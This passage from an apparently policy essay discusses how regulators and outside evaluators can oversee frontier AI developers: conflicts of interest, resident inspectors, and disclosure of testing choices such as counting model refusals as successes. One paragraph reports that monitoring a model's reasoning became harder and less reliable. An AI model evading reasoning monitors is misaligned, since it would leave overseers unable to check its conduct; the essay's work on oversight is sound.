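People inside a company also learn things that nobody meant to show them, by overhearing conversations and picking up how engineers solve problems. A search at the door can't detect this knowledge. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators away from unrelated work and making them wait before they join a competitor. Senior American bank examiners already face a one-year ban on paid work for a bank they have supervised. A similar ban on working for the inspected developer would address the kind of job offer that METR disclosed.

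Courts can also compel companies to disclose information. After a breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to produce a security consultant's report on it. An evaluator's notes on a failed safeguard could similarly end up in a lawsuit, and a company that expects this may show evaluators less. Charnock and colleagues mention clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. Such clauses would encourage companies to take part, but they would also let companies suppress the worst findings, and that harm seems to outweigh the benefit.

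### Officials inside the company

In this scheme, evaluators take serious concerns first to a senior employee, then to the company's board or a similar body, and go to the government only if neither acts. A regulator could therefore be among the last to hear that a safeguard does not work. The scheme suits a country where nobody can compel access, but a regulator with legal powers has little reason to wait.

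Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier companies, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). In the United States, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) also proposes placing examiners at the companies. A resident team could notice things that the AI Office had not thought to request, such as a group of accounts that skips a classifier. But most of the companies do their research in the United States, so EU officials would probably need consent from the companies or the US government to work there.

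METR's main weakness is that it depends on an invitation, which resident officials would not need. However, these officials would still take what they learned with them when they left, and governments have interests of their own. An examiner from an agency that also conducts cyberattacks would have a conflict of interest when working with a team that studies software flaws. Private evaluators are less likely to use what they learn for military purposes, but they can't order a company to fix a problem. A regulator could combine the two approaches by choosing the private evaluators, setting their questions, and giving them the right to report to it directly. It would then have their findings and could send someone back to check any it doubted.

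Inspectors need enough skill to understand what they see on the screen. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Few organisations can do this work now, and people who spend three months inside one company are not testing another company's models during that time.

### The choices behind a result

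Even an accurate result can omit the choices behind it that a regulator most needs to question. Martino Lena argues that developers make many decisions that look technical but depend on values, such as what counts as safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive, and when to stop testing. The EU Code requires some justifications but lets developers decide how much to explain. Officials may therefore read a result without realising that it depends on a rule the developer chose.

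Suppose 100 hours of testing have a 40% chance of finding a certain weakness in a classifier. A developer that tests for 100 hours has a 60% chance of missing it. Another that runs five such rounds, each with an independent 40% chance of finding it, has about an 8% chance of missing it. Both developers could truthfully report that their testing found no such weakness. The regulator needs to know how long they tested and whether they fixed that length in advance or stopped when the schedule ran out.

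Martino Lena cites an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused a task meant to measure what it could do, and a refusal does not show whether it was able to do the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, so it was more likely to overestimate the model's abilities than to underestimate them. A model that completed 40 tasks out of 100, failed 30 and refused 30 would score 70% under OpenAI's rule, 40% if refusals counted as failures, and 57% if they were excluded. OpenAI disclosed its rule and had a good reason for it, but a regulator comparing its score with another company's could be badly misled if the other company used a different rule.

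Her second example is OpenAI's decision to release Astra even though it had found that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI relied mainly on the model's alignment and said it would not accept any further loss in monitoring. Better measurements could show how much the monitoring had weakened, but not how much weakening is acceptable.

Martino Lena wants the AI Office to make such decisions visible by keeping a public list of the points in a model's lifecycle where developers have to make them. Each developer would record what it decided at each point and on what principle. The Office would not prescribe the decisions, but it could compare companies and question those that repeatedly chose differently from the rest.

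Testing decisions and the reasons for them are among the safest things to disclose. A statement that testers stopped after 100 hours, or that refusals count as successes, would help an attacker very little and a rival only slightly more, so developers could give it to a regulator in writing and often publish it. Companies might still write bland reasons afterwards for decisions made in a hurry. An inspector inside the company could catch this by comparing the stated reasons with staff messages from the time of the decision.
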